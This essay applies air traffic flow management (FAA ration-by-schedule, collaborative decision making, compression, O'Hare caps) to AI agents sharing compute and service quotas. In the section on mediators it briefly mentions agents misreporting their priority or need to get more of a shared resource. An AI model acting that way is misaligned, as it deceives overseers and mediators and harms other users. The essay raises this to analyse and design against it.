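# Getting AI agents to count the costs they impose on shared infrastructure: lessons from air traffic flow management

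## Shared capacity and agents that serve one principal

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it serves. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) uses "principal" both for a shopper who sends an agent to compare prices and for the business whose agents answer. Agents of many principals run on the same computing clusters, query the same websites and bid in the same markets, and when one of these resources nears its limit, each agent's use slows everyone else's. The load is growing fast. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI models, handled 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion a week in March 2026 (a token is a fragment of text, the unit in which providers bill).

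Air traffic is an older case of the same problem. Competing airlines share runways, and air traffic flow management fits their flights to the capacity of runways and airspace. From 1998, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this using live data from the airlines and rules such as ration-by-schedule, which assigns scarce landing times in the order of the published timetable.

In 2026, United and American, the two largest carriers at Chicago's O'Hare airport, were competing for market share there, and the airlines' published summer schedules passed 3,080 takeoffs and landings on peak days. That was 14.9% more than the year before, when only 56% of departures and 58% of arrivals ran without delay. The FAA's order, *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026), therefore capped the airport at 2,708 operations a day. Ordinary business incentives are enough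 to cause this kind of overscheduling, because an added flight earns the airline fares and strengthens its position at the hub, while much of the delay it causes falls on other airlines' passengers. In July the FAA extended the cap through October 30, 2027, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Both carriers praised the extension, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA extends flight cuts at Chicago O'Hare for another year*. United had fought the original order in the spring, so the praise may be partly politeness, but it is also consistent with a situation in which neither carrier would cut flights alone and both benefit when a rule makes both cut.

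*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a case in which AI agents are in the same position. A team of agents shares a fixed pool of credits for calling an outside software service, and the pool refills once a day. Each agent does best on its own task by calling the service whenever a call helps. When they all do this, the pool runs out well before the refill and every task stalls, including those of agents that made few calls.

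Making the agent more faithful to its principal does not help here, and if anything, a more diligent agent empties the credit pool sooner. *Alignment* usually means getting one agent to pursue one person's goals reliably, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls insufficient because people's goals conflict. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) states that an agent perfectly aligned with organisation B should not be expected to be aligned with organisation A. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together produce disastrous outcomes. The argument about the credit pool requires only a milder version of this claim.

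### What the ninth request costs

The delay that an agent imposes on others is an external cost, meaning one that the user who causes it does not bear. An agent internalizes this cost when it takes the cost into account in its own decisions, because of a price, a rule, a reward or its own values. *Regulation of a single-server queue* (2020) defines the external cost in a queue as the total waiting time that other customers would save if one customer gave up its request.

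Suppose a service can handle m requests a minute and n arrive. In the textbook model, with one server, random arrivals, random service times and first come, first served, the average delay (waiting plus service) is

1/(m − n) minutes.

If m is 10, the average delay is 1/2, or half a minute, with eight requests a minute, and 1/1, or a full minute, with nine. The user who sends the ninth request decides whether the answer is worth a one-minute wait. But that request also delays each of the other eight by half a minute, or 4 minutes in total, so it adds 5 minutes of delay, of which its sender bears one.

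The same request at a quiet hour barely delays others. Going from two requests a minute to three adds a total of about two seconds of delay across the other two. The delay a request imposes on others therefore depends heavily on timing, and a user's own delay is a poor guide to it.

In *Revenue and Social Welfare Maximization in Service Systems*, Burnetas and Economou (2026) work out how many requests arrive if nobody intervenes, assuming each user gains a fixed benefit from service and loses a fixed amount per minute of delay. Suppose the benefit equals the loss from one minute of delay, and m is still 10. Users keep joining as long as the delay is under a minute, so arrivals settle at n = 9. Each user then loses as much by waiting as they gain from the service, so the users as a group gain nothing.

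The total net benefit is highest at a lower rate, where the delay that one more request adds for everybody, including its sender, equals the benefit it brings. That condition is m/(m − n)² = 1, which gives n ≈ 6.84. Delay falls to about 19 seconds, and each request gives its sender a net gain worth 41 seconds. Reducing requests by roughly a quarter therefore produces a net benefit where there was none before.

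Burnetas and Economou also compare independent users with a group whose leader decides how many of its members join. The leader chooses the lower rate even without a fee, because every minute of delay falls on a member of the group. Most real users are somewhere between these two cases. If one company sends four of the other eight requests, it bears two of the four extra minutes itself. For the same reason, a large airline takes into account some, but not all, of the congestion it causes.

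These numbers come from a toy model. A real computing cluster has many processors and handles requests in batches, and its users do not all value an answer equally. Delay should still climb steeply as use nears capacity. The delay a job imposes on others also depends on its length. By the formula in *Regulation of a single-server queue*, when nine jobs a minute already arrive, one extra job of average length (six seconds) adds about 8.6 minutes to the others' total waiting time. A job ten times as long adds about 126 minutes, nearly fifteen times as much. He et al. point out that a flat price per token cannot capture the external cost on a shared AI service, because two requests with the same token count can impose quite different waits.

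### Ways to close the gap

Economists usually propose charging a price. *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) describes a mechanism in which each customer pays the expected cost its service imposes on the others. In the example above, a fee worth 41 seconds of waiting lowers arrivals from 9 to 6.84, and at that rate the external cost of one more request is also 41 seconds. But setting the fee requires knowing this cost, which changes with the hour and the job.

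A quota reaches the same total by admitting only 6.84 requests a minute, but it doesn't guarantee that those requests are the valuable ones. An article in Resources makes this complaint about airport slots, which are rights to land or take off at a stated time. An airline may use a peak-hour slot for a smaller aircraft than would be desirable. Quotas can also make access fairer. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests caps or priority queues for platforms where the agents of well-resourced users keep taking the scarce appointments.

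Sharing information about congestion doesn't charge users or restrict what they do. Some congestion occurs only because users don't know the queue is long, and those who find out may come back later. But a user willing to wait three minutes will still join a one-minute queue, however good the data. Many AI agents also run on the same model and may interpret a shared message the same way, so a warning about one crowded route can send them all to another.

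*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) raises this problem for roads, computing services and electricity demand.

Rewarding users for releasing capacity reduces waste. An airline that plans to cancel a flight still holds that flight's landing slot, and has little reason to return it if it gets nothing back. If the airline gets something useful in return, such as a better time for another of its flights, it has a reason to release the slot so that another airline can use it. The reward does not reduce the number of flights that airlines schedule, and could even increase it, because a user who gets claims for free and earns something by releasing them has a reason to claim more than it needs.

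The remaining option is the agent's own disposition to spare others, which developers do try to instil. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes the principals for whom the company's model Claude acts from third parties, whose interests Claude should still give weight to. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise expects a model that fills in details by itself to control real-world side effects carefully. Reid and colleagues doubt that restraint can achieve much, because an organisation that configures its agents to hold back soon loses out to those that do not. This is a good objection to restraint that each customer chooses separately. It is a weaker objection to a disposition that a developer trains into a model for all its customers, although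 customers could then switch to a less considerate model.

### Mediators and truthful reports

Most of these remedies need a mediator, a body that holds everyone's reports and carries out allocations and exchanges. For US air traffic this is the FAA. On a computing cluster it is the operator, working through scheduling software. The mediator can see the total load, which no single user can, but it depends on users for much of the other information it needs. Only the airline knows early that it will cancel a flight, and only the principal knows how urgent a job is. Reid and colleagues list the obvious abuse, in which an agent misreports its priority or its need in order to get more of a shared resource.

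A rule is incentive-compatible for a given kind of information if no participant gains by misreporting it. Suppose two companies, A and B, share ten hours of processor time and each needs six. The mediator asks how many hours each needs and divides the ten in proportion to their answers. If both report honestly, each gets five hours. If A claims to need twelve and B reports honestly, A gets 6⅔ hours and B gets 3⅓, so the rule is not incentive-compatible.

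Under a different rule, each company may have up to five hours, and whatever one does not ask for goes to the other if it wants more. A still gets five hours whether it claims twelve or a hundred. This rule is incentive-compatible with respect to the amount each company needs.

The rule still has two weaknesses. First, it removes the gain from lying about need but gives A no reason to report its need accurately. If A needs only three hours tonight but asks for five out of habit, A loses nothing, B goes short, and two hours stand idle. Second, the rule doesn't protect against lies about identity. If A opens a second account, the mediator counts three users and gives each 3⅓ hours, so A again gets 6⅔.

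The FAA relied on this sort of reasoning in its O'Hare order. It had to divide 2,708 operations among airlines and used their approved schedules from summer 2025 as the baseline. United objected and proposed several alternatives, including the schedules approved for summer 2026. The FAA answered in the Federal Register that if airlines expected cuts to start from the current season's schedules, they might file unrealistic ones to improve their negotiating position. An airline can't pad last year's schedule, but it can fly more this year in the hope of a larger share next year, so the older baseline weakens the incentive to inflate without removing it.

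### Five questions for any rationing rule

1. **Who counts as one claimant?** A claimant is the unit that a rationing rule treats as one user, such as an airline, an account or a company. Airlines are few and hold licences. Accounts are cheap, and Shahidi and colleagues note that a person whom a platform bans can simply open more of them.

2. **What sets the size of a claim?** It may be past use, a current request, a payment or an equal share. Past use is hard to fake but gives little credit for earlier restraint. Spirit Airlines told the FAA that it had already cut its O'Hare operations to about half their summer 2024 peak, and asked that the reductions fall on the two dominant carriers. The FAA kept the 2025 baseline.

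3. **What does a truthful report cost?** If an airline loses a slot by announcing a cancellation early, it will announce late. The same goes for an agent whose job drops down the queue once it admits that the job can wait.

4. **What does a released unit earn?** In the credit pool the answer is nothing, since a credit that one agent saves is a credit that another agent spends. At O'Hare, airlines at least keep their priority in the next corresponding season for the flight times that the FAA cut.

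5. **Who pays for excess demand?** In an open queue everybody does, in waiting time. Under a price the sender pays, and under a quota the cost falls on whoever the mediator turns away. The FAA considered leaving the O'Hare schedules alone in 2026 and handling the overload day by day with its routine traffic management tools. It rejected the idea as unsustainable over a whole summer. Those tools can share out the delay once too many flights are on the timetable, but the airline that put them there pays no charge for having done so.

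## Ration-by-schedule and shared flight data

When more flights are heading for an airport than can land there, the FAA usually runs a ground delay program, which holds some of them at their origin. Until 1981, as Butler recounts in *Optimization Model with Fairness Objective for Air Traffic Management* (1998), aircraft routinely took off as soon as they were ready. If the destination was congested, they circled until they could land or ran low on fuel and went somewhere else. After the air traffic controllers' strike that year, the FAA had flights wait on the ground instead, which is safer and burns much less fuel.

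To plan a program, specialists at the FAA's national command center compare the arrivals they expect at an airport each hour with the number it will be able to land given the weather and the runways in use. They decide when the program starts and ends, what hourly rate to plan for, and from how far away it will hold flights. If low cloud is expected to cut the rate from 30 landings an hour to 15, their software creates one arrival slot every four minutes. It then assigns each flight a slot and subtracts the flying time to get a departure time. A flight with a 12:40 slot and 90 minutes of flying time has to take off at 11:10, give or take five minutes.

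Each airline may then cancel flights and swap the rest among its slots, so that an aircraft full of connecting passengers lands ahead of a half-empty one. After that, the FAA fills unused slots through a procedure called compression and revises the program as the forecast changes. If the weather clears early, the FAA cancels the program, and the flights it has already delayed will have waited unnecessarily.

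Jensen (1999), in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, counted 96 days with ground delay programs at San Francisco in the first nine months of 1998, about one day in three, and 34 at Newark. The order in which the FAA assigned slots was therefore a weekly concern for an airline with many flights to San Francisco.

### Grover-Jack and the double penalty

Before 1998, an algorithm called Grover-Jack set that order. It ranked flights by their most recent estimated time of arrival and assigned them to the available slots in that sequence. This was first come, first served, but based on estimated arrival times, and the airline usually knew before the FAA did when an estimate was wrong.

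In Butler's example, three airlines have eleven flights due between 7:00 and 8:30 at an airport that can land only one every ten minutes. Airline A learns that its flight 1, due at 7:00, has a mechanical fault and will be half an hour late. If A reports this before the FAA runs the program, the flight's estimated arrival becomes 7:30, seven flights move ahead of it, and it lands at 8:10. The fault accounts for 30 minutes of the delay and the program adds another 40. Airlines called this the double penalty.

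The name is a little misleading, since a flight that had always been due at 7:30 would have waited just as long. A's real loss is the 7:00 slot. If A had not reported the delay, the FAA would have given it slots at 7:00, 7:10 and 8:00 for its three early flights. A could then have moved flight 2 up to 7:00 and flight 7 up to 7:10, and put flight 1, the late one, at 8:00. Flight 1 would have landed ten minutes earlier than it did after an honest report, and flight 7 would have landed 40 minutes earlier.

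Cancellations raised the same problem, and staying silent about them did more harm. With all eleven flights operating, the program imposes 320 minutes of delay, 70 of them on A. Suppose A cancels flight 1. If it announces this before slots are assigned, every later flight moves up one slot, total delay falls to 220 minutes, and A's share falls to 40. If A instead cancels after receiving its slots, it can move flights 2 and 7 up by itself, as Jensen shows with the same list, and its own delay falls to 10 minutes. But A has no flight that can use the 8:00 slot and no other airline may take it, so total delay is 260 minutes. Waiting saves A 30 minutes and adds 70 minutes to the other two airlines' combined delay.

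Butler writes that airlines therefore held information back. *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs* (Ball, Hoffman and Vossen, 2002) describes the flight data used in the old programs as outdated and full of omissions, redundancies and errors.

### From the 1993 experiments to the launch

According to the FAA's *History* of its work with the airlines, the FAA/Airline Data Exchange experiment of September 1993 tested whether updated schedules from the airlines changed traffic managers' decisions. *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) judges that the updates improved those decisions. In August 1994 the command center ran exercises with people making the decisions, and the delay they assigned to airlines fell by 10 to 40 percent. A joint exercise with the airlines that December,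 which also tried out compression, produced reductions of 10 to 35 percent. These were rehearsals in which nobody had a competitor to outwit, so they are better evidence of the value of good data than of whether airlines would keep supplying it.

This led to collaborative decision making (CDM), in which the FAA and the airlines share live flight data and each airline chooses how to use its own slots. *Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Chen and colleagues, 2000) explains CDM as a bargain. The FAA needed real-time information that only the airlines had, and the airlines wanted more control over their flights during a program, especially where money was at stake.

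The private network that CDM needed, known as the AOCnet or CDMnet, went into operation in July 1997 with seven airlines. It linked their operations centers to the FAA's command center and to a hub at the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a federal research institute. Airlines reported cancellations, mechanical delays and newly created flights. The hub merged these reports with the FAA's own data and, every five minutes, sent everyone on the network a list of all flights with their current status.

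Both sides viewed that list in the same software, the Flight Schedule Monitor, which compares expected arrivals with an airport's capacity and lets users model a ground delay program before it begins. Airlines could model a program but could not start or change one. Previously, airline staff had learned this kind of information late, often after the relevant decision had been made, or not at all.

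Only members received the list. Airports and private operators soon asked for access but met resistance, partly over privacy and partly because suppliers thought the data too valuable to give away.

The new programs started at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998, reached New York's LaGuardia and St. Louis in April, and covered all major US airports from September. In 2000 the FAA moved them from prototype to operational status. By then the airlines had tested the rules in repeated war games, in which their staff and the FAA's traffic managers simulated bad days, and had agreed on a replacement for Grover-Jack.

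### Ranking by the published timetable

The replacement, ration-by-schedule (RBS), has two steps:

1. Put the flights in the order of their originally published arrival times.
2. Take the first flight that has no slot and give it the earliest free slot that it could have met on its published schedule. Repeat until every flight has one.

The published times come from the Official Airline Guide and are fixed weeks in advance. Nothing an airline reports on the day is used in the calculation. Slots belong to the airline, not the flight, so an airline whose flight is late or cancelled keeps the slot and may use it for any of its other flights that can arrive in time. The operational version must also handle complications such as aircraft already in the air and airports where an earlier program is still running.

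Ball, Vossen and Hoffman, in *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making*, give an example with eight flights operated by American (AAL), United (UAL), US Airways (USA) and Continental (COA). The flights are scheduled to land one minute apart, starting at 12:00, but the airport can take only one every two minutes. Suppose UAL1, due at 12:02, won't be ready to land until 12:06.

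| Flight | Published arrival | Slot under RBS | Grover-Jack, if United reports the delay | RBS, if United reports the delay and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| AAL2 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:02 | 12:02 |
| UAL1 | 12:02 | 12:04 | 12:10 | 12:08 |
| USA1 | 12:03 | 12:06 | 12:04 | 12:06 |
| UAL2 | 12:04 | 12:08 | 12:06 | 12:04 |
| COA1 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 12:08 | 12:10 |
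| USA2 | 12:06 | 12:12 | 12:12 | 12:12 |
| AAL3 | 12:07 | 12:14 | 12:14 | 12:14 |

If United reports the delay under Grover-Jack, UAL1 drops behind USA1, UAL2 and COA1 and ties with USA2. UAL1 then lands at 12:10 if it wins the tie and at 12:12 if it loses, while UAL2 lands at 12:06. If United doesn't report the delay, Grover-Jack uses the old estimates and assigns United the 12:04 and 12:08 slots. United can then swap its two flights, so that UAL2 lands at 12:04 and UAL1 at 12:08, each at least two minutes earlier than if United had reported the delay.

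Under RBS, United gets the 12:04 and 12:08 slots whatever it reports. It can tell the FAA about UAL1 at once, make the same swap, and end up with the same result as when it stayed silent under the old rule. In terms of the five questions about rationing rules, an airline no longer loses anything by reporting truthfully, and the size of its claim depends on a timetable it can no longer change. The FAA had a similar reason for preferring the 2025 baseline when it cut flights at O'Hare.

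Because the initial ration ignores delays and cancellations on the day, it gives airlines no incentive to misreport them. But an airline still gets more slots by publishing more flights, and later steps of the program do use airlines' reports. Ball, Chen and colleagues warned in 2000 that an airline could sometimes gain by announcing a delay late.

RBS also gives United no positive reason to report that a flight can't use its slot. That hardly matters in this example, because all eight slots are used either way and the delays total 28 minutes in each of the last three columns. United's honest report under Grover-Jack only shifted four minutes of delay from US Airways and Continental to United. But if United had no second flight that could use the 12:04 slot and didn't report this, the slot would go empty. The purpose of Compression is to reward airlines for releasing such slots.

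### What RBS makes fair, and for whom

Airlines accepted RBS because it honoured their existing belief that publishing an arrival weeks ahead meant they in some sense owned the capacity for it. Ball and colleagues later showed, in the 2002 paper, that the rule also has an exact fairness property. Under RBS, nobody can cut one flight's delay without giving another flight a delay at least as long as the first flight's original delay.

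AAL3 has the longest delay in the eight-flight example, at seven minutes. Swapping places with USA2 would cut AAL3's delay to five minutes but raise USA2's to eight. Swapping with COA1 instead would cut AAL3's delay to three minutes but raise COA1's to nine.

Let d(i) be the number of flights delayed by i minutes and T the longest delay. RBS minimizes the list d(T), d(T−1), …, d(0) in lexicographic order. It first makes the number of flights with the longest delay as small as possible, then the number with the next longest delay, and so on.

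The proof works by exchanging pairs of flights. Take two flights with published times f and g, where f is earlier, and two slots s and t, where s is earlier and both flights could use it. If the later-scheduled flight gets the earlier slot, the other flight waits t − f minutes. After they exchange slots, the delays are s − f and t − g, both shorter than t − f. Each such exchange therefore reduces the larger of the two delays, and repeating it until no such pairs remain gives the RBS order. Giving each slot in turn to the available flight furthest behind its timetable produces the same order.

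This fairness does not add to the total minutes of delay. Total delay is the sum of the slot times minus the sum of the published times, so it is the same in any order as long as the same flights fill the same slots. But a minute of delay matters more on some flights than on others, and RBS treats an aircraft with 50 passengers and one with 300 alike. Ball and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the FAA's charter requires the agency to treat flights equally, and that it would need to know about connecting passengers, crews and aircraft rotations to do better. They would leave such choices to the airlines.

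That argument is persuasive for swaps within an airline, but it doesn't address a full aircraft of one airline stuck behind a nearly empty one of another. Liu and Hansen (2024), in *Excess Delay from GDP*, mention a simulation of Newark's 2007 traffic in which rationing by number of passengers cut passenger delay and wasted fuel considerably without adding to flight delay. Such a rule would again depend on numbers that airlines supply, unless it used seat counts instead, and it would favour carriers with large aircraft. Airlines that fly small aircraft would probably not agree to it in a war game.

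### Flights that a program cannot hold

The guarantee also covers only the flights to which the FAA applies RBS. The FAA exempts aircraft already in the air and usually exempts flights from distant airports, because it would have to hold them at the gate many hours before anyone knows whether the fog will lift.

When a flight is exempt, other flights absorb the delay it avoids. Suppose AAL3 is exempt because it is already airborne from California. It takes the 12:08 slot, the first after its published time. This saves American six minutes and pushes back three competitors' flights, UAL2, COA1 and USA2, by two minutes each.

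If exemptions were spread proportionally across airlines, this would even out over a season. Ball and colleagues checked this using ground delay programs at Boston's Logan airport from January to April 2001. They compared what each carrier got with what it would have got if RBS had applied to every flight. US Airways lost 11 minutes a flight because of the exemptions, and the regional airline CommutAir (code UCA) lost 18. This is probably because a carrier with mostly short routes into Boston has few exempt flights, and the program can hold the rest.

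Their correction first runs RBS over all flights due during the program, including exempt ones, to determine each airline's share of the slots. The program still does not delay exempt flights, but the slots they occupy count against their airline's share. An optimization model then distributes the delay over the remaining flights so that each airline comes as close as possible to its share. In the example, American's other flights would wait longer to make up for AAL3.

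This method cut the calculated loss at Boston from 11 minutes a flight to 2 for US Airways, and from 18 to 5 for UCA. The calculation used past programs, and no flights were actually scheduled this way. Some bias is bound to remain, because an airline whose flights are nearly all exempt has few flights it can delay to compensate the other airlines. Still, most of the unfairness came from failing to count slots that the airlines had used, which is fairly easy to fix.

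### Evidence that the data improved

The assessment Ball, Hoffman and colleagues published in April 2000 is the main source on whether airlines' information improved. Two of its five authors worked for the FAA and two for Metron, the firm that had hosted the December 1994 exercise, so they had a stake in the findings, but they are frank about results that disappointed them.

One measure of how well the FAA could predict departures was the average error of all the forecasts made in the six hours before a flight left, with each forecast weighted by how long it stood. If the forecast was ten minutes off for the whole six hours, the average error was ten minutes. On days with a ground delay program, the average error for flights to San Francisco fell from 28.8 minutes in January 1998 to 26.0 in June 1999. For Newark, it fell from 25.5 to 22.3. These figures are for single months, and the weather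 differs from month to month. A running average starting in January 1997 fell somewhat more, by 3.4 minutes at San Francisco and 5.6 at Newark.

The decline had begun before the new programs did. Ball and colleagues point out that the airlines had been sending in data for several months by then. That is a fair defense of data sharing, but it weakens the case for crediting RBS, because the airlines started sharing when they could still be penalized for it under Grover-Jack. They may, however, have started because they knew RBS was coming.

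NEXTOR's *Collaborative Decision Making for Air Traffic Management*, a 1998 assessment by an FAA-funded university research center, makes a cleaner comparison between two forecasts for the same flights over six weeks in February and March 1998. One forecast came from the old system, and the other included the airlines' messages. On program days, the messages reduced the average error from 30.9 to 27.2 minutes at San Francisco and from 35.4 to 28.2 minutes at Newark. At San Francisco, they improved the forecast for 45 percent of flights, worsened it for 16 percent and made no difference to the rest. Weather and traffic can't explain this gap, because both forecasts covered the same days.

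The bigger change was in cancellation notices. Ball and colleagues report that, on average, the FAA used to learn of a cancelled flight 29 minutes after its planned departure, and under CDM learned of it 48 minutes before, which is 77 minutes earlier.

The 29 minutes is an estimate of what would have happened without the airlines' messages. Ball and colleagues removed those messages from the record for the same cancelled flights and worked out when the old system would have detected each cancellation. The answer depends on how long that system waited before it wrote off a flight that showed no activity. They assumed that it did not wait at all, which is generous to the old system. Experts at the Volpe center thought two hours was more realistic. On that assumption, the average notice moves from 49 minutes after planned departure without the messages to 44 minutes before it with them, a gain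 of 93 minutes. Taken literally, the no-wait assumption doesn't fit the 29-minute figure, because a system that wrote off every inactive flight at its planned departure could not have detected a cancellation later than that. The wait may have been counted from updated departure times.

Ball and colleagues also attribute the 77 minutes to two different airports, first San Francisco and then, in the next paragraph, Newark. NEXTOR gives separate figures for each airport for January to May 1998. With the airlines' messages, average notice was 47 minutes before departure at Newark and 44 at San Francisco. Without them, the estimates range from 29 to 64 minutes after departure at Newark and from 19 to 49 at San Francisco. So the pair of 29 and 48 appears to be Newark's, and the pair of 49 and 44 San Francisco's. On NEXTOR's numbers, the gain is between 63 and 111 minutes, depending on the airport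 and the assumption.

Even the low end is useful, because the FAA plans programs only a few hours ahead and cancellations come in bunches. On 79 percent of days in those five months, San Francisco had at least one four-hour stretch with 28 or more cancellations, an average of at least seven an hour. A specialist who doesn't know about them will hold other flights on the ground to make room for aircraft that are not coming. One specialist told NEXTOR that better notice of cancellations was the greatest benefit of CDM.

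Neither study shows how much of this came from removing the double penalty, because reporting a cancellation also became easier at about the same time. Before CDM, an airline had to telephone the command center or send in a substitution. The new network let it report the cancellation in a direct message, and some of the gain is surely due to that convenience.

### What better data did for the programs

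Benefits to actual traffic are harder to find. Ball and colleagues scored each program by how closely the actual flow of arrivals matched the plan, with 100 as a perfect match. San Francisco's running average rose from 92.3 in January 1998 to 92.8 in March 1999, which they consider probably not statistically significant, and Newark's hardly changed. NEXTOR found that delays in the air increased substantially between early 1997 and early 1998. Most of that increase had occurred by November 1997, before the new programs started, and NEXTOR could not say whether CDM had made delays better or worse.

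The FAA also hoped to cancel fewer programs at the last minute, after flights had already waited out their delays. St. Louis improved greatly, and Ball and colleagues credit good data from the two airlines that dominated the airport. Some other airports did not improve at all.

Most of the command center's specialists told NEXTOR that they were producing better programs. They could now change the landing rate or extend a program while it was running. Previously, they had to use cruder measures, such as adding the same delay to every flight. The airlines were also enthusiastic. United estimated that it saved 11,000 minutes in the first month and a half, worth $3 million to $4 million. That is around $300 a minute, more than ten times the $25 that Ball and colleagues use as a conservative industry standard. United may have overestimated the savings, or it may have used its new freedom to reduce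 the delays that cost it most, in which case an average cost per minute understates the benefit.

Some of the gains came from the shared data alone. On at least two occasions, United used it to decide how many flights to cancel before a ground delay program at O'Hare, and cancelled 25 percent fewer than it normally would have. US Airways used the Flight Schedule Monitor to run its own ground delay program, holding back its flights when too many were about to reach one of its hubs. An airline bears much of the congestion it causes at its own hub, so good data can be enough to make it hold flights back.

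### Ration-by-schedule in 2026

The FAA still runs ground delay programs. Its current guidance for pilots, *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, describes a process that assigns arrival slots, derives departure times from them and provides for "equitable assignment of delays to all system users". It does not name the rule that decides the order. The FAA's operating instructions for traffic managers, in *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal*, also have a section on the programs.

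Judging by other sources, RBS very probably still sets the initial order among scheduled flights, 28 years after its introduction. Liu and Hansen wrote in 2024 that specialists run RBS once they have settled a program's rate and scope, and Aero Corner's *What Is a Ground Stop?*, an explainer for travellers, gives the same account in 2026. The procedures around RBS have changed. According to the NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, programs used to run in one of two modes and now run only in a third, the Unified Delay Program. Business aviation has a particular interest in such details because many of its flights appear in no published timetable, so a rule based on timetables has no natural place for them.

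Liu and Hansen examined 1,210 programs at 33 US airports in 2019. They estimated that the flights held by these programs landed, on average, 35 minutes later than they would have if they had left without the assigned delay and queued in the air. Some of this difference results from keeping aircraft out of holding patterns. The rest comes from landing rates that the FAA set too low or revised too late, and from aircraft that left the gate or reached the runway at a different time than planned.

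## Compression and slot credit substitution

Under ration-by-schedule (RBS), an airline that cancels a flight keeps the slot. At its hub, where its flights arrive every few minutes, it can usually move a later flight into the slot. An airline with four flights a day into the same airport often can't, because its next flight may be two hours behind and can't leave before its scheduled departure. The airline then holds a slot that none of its flights can reach and no other airline may use.

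If the FAA simply passed such a slot on, the airline would gain nothing by reporting it, and a competitor would land earlier. Before collaborative decision making (CDM), airlines withheld information partly because of the double penalty and partly because they feared helping competitors, according to Ball and Vossen's *Dynamic Slot Exchange Mechanisms in Air Traffic Management* (2004). Keeping quiet also lets an airline change its mind if a mechanic repairs the aircraft.

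Some slots never open up. An airline may be willing to cancel a lightly booked flight if that lets another of its flights arrive an hour earlier, but if it can't be sure of that benefit, it operates both. Howard (2003), in *ETMS/ATMS System Requirements*, the FAA's specification of slot credit substitution, treats this as the worst case because the airport then handles a flight that the airline would have cancelled.

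Compression, which the FAA introduced with RBS in 1998, rewards an airline for a slot it has already released. Slot credit substitution (SCS), which followed in 2003, lets the airline arrange the reward before it cancels the flight.

### How compression fills a slot

For each flight, the software needs to know the slot it has now and the earliest slot it could use. Compression can move the flight anywhere between the two, but never later than its present slot. Ball and colleagues set out the procedure in their 2002 paper:

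1. Take an open slot and note which airline owns it.
2. Find the owner's first flight, in the current order, that could use the slot. If there is one, move it up.
3. If there is none, find the first flight of any other airline that could use the slot, and move that one up.
4. Give the slot that this flight has just left to the owner of the open slot. Treat it as the new open slot and go back to step 2.
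5. If no flight can use the open slot, leave it empty and take the next one on the list.

In the RBS example, eight flights are due one minute apart from 12:00 at an airport that can land one every two minutes. Suppose American cancels AAL2, which has the 12:02 slot. No flight can land before its published time, so American can't use the slot for its only later flight, AAL3, which isn't due until 12:07. UAL1 is the first flight that can use it, so it moves up from 12:04.

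American now owns 12:04. AAL3 can't use that either, so USA1 takes it and leaves 12:06 to American. UAL2 moves up to 12:06 and leaves 12:08 to American. AAL3 can land at 12:08, so it moves there from 12:14.

| Flight | Published arrival | Slot before | Slot after compression | Slot if all move up in timetable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| AAL2 | 12:01 | 12:02 | cancelled | cancelled |
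| UAL1 | 12:02 | 12:04 | 12:02 | 12:02 |
| USA1 | 12:03 | 12:06 | 12:04 | 12:04 |
| UAL2 | 12:04 | 12:08 | 12:06 | 12:06 |
| COA1 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 12:10 | 12:08 |
| USA2 | 12:06 | 12:12 | 12:12 | 12:10 |
| AAL3 | 12:07 | 12:14 | 12:08 | 12:12 |

American's release saves 12 minutes of delay. American gets six of them, United four and US Airways two. The 12:14 slot stays open because the example has no later flights. In a real program, the next airline's flight would move up into it and the chain would continue.

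The last column of the table shows the obvious alternative, moving every later flight up one place to close the gap. This also saves 12 minutes, but American gets only two of them. Compression gives American four more minutes, which Continental's COA1 and US Airways' USA2 would otherwise have shared. Neither flight is later than it was before the cancellation, so neither airline has much reason to object, but Continental gains nothing from American's release of the slot.

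The reward also slightly reduces the kind of fairness that RBS provides. After compression, the longest delay is six minutes, for USA2. It would have been five minutes if the flights had moved up in timetable order.

An airline's gain depends on how soon it has another flight that can use a slot. If AAL3 did not exist, the open slot would pass down the whole line, five flights from other airlines would each gain two minutes, and American would get nothing. An airline with a single flight in the program therefore has no more reason to report a cancellation than it had under RBS alone, though it loses nothing by reporting.

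Compression also reduces delay in Butler's eleven-flight example, in which airline A cancelled a flight and was left with an 8:00 slot it couldn't use. Jensen shows that compression moves each of the last four flights, including one of A's, ten minutes earlier. This cuts A's delay from 10 minutes to zero and the total from 260 minutes to 220, the lowest possible for the remaining flights at that landing rate.

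Under the old Grover-Jack rule, A did better by not reporting the cancellation until it had its slots. With RBS and compression, A gets its best result only if it reports the cancellation.

### Barter without prices

Ball and colleagues describe compression as barter, with the FAA as mediator. The standing offer for each flight in the program is to exchange its slot for any earlier one it can use. For a cancelled flight, the offer is instead to exchange its slot for a later one that the airline's next available flight can use. The software, rather than the airlines, creates these offers from the flight data and then finds a set of exchanges that fit together.

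These trades need no payment because, as Vossen, Ball and Montebello (2004) point out in *Dynamic Airline Slot Exchange during Ground Delay Programs*, the owner always exchanges a slot worth nothing to it for one worth something. American could not use 12:02 at all, so any usable slot was an improvement. This also limits compression, because an airline never has to give up a slot it can use, however little it gains from using it.

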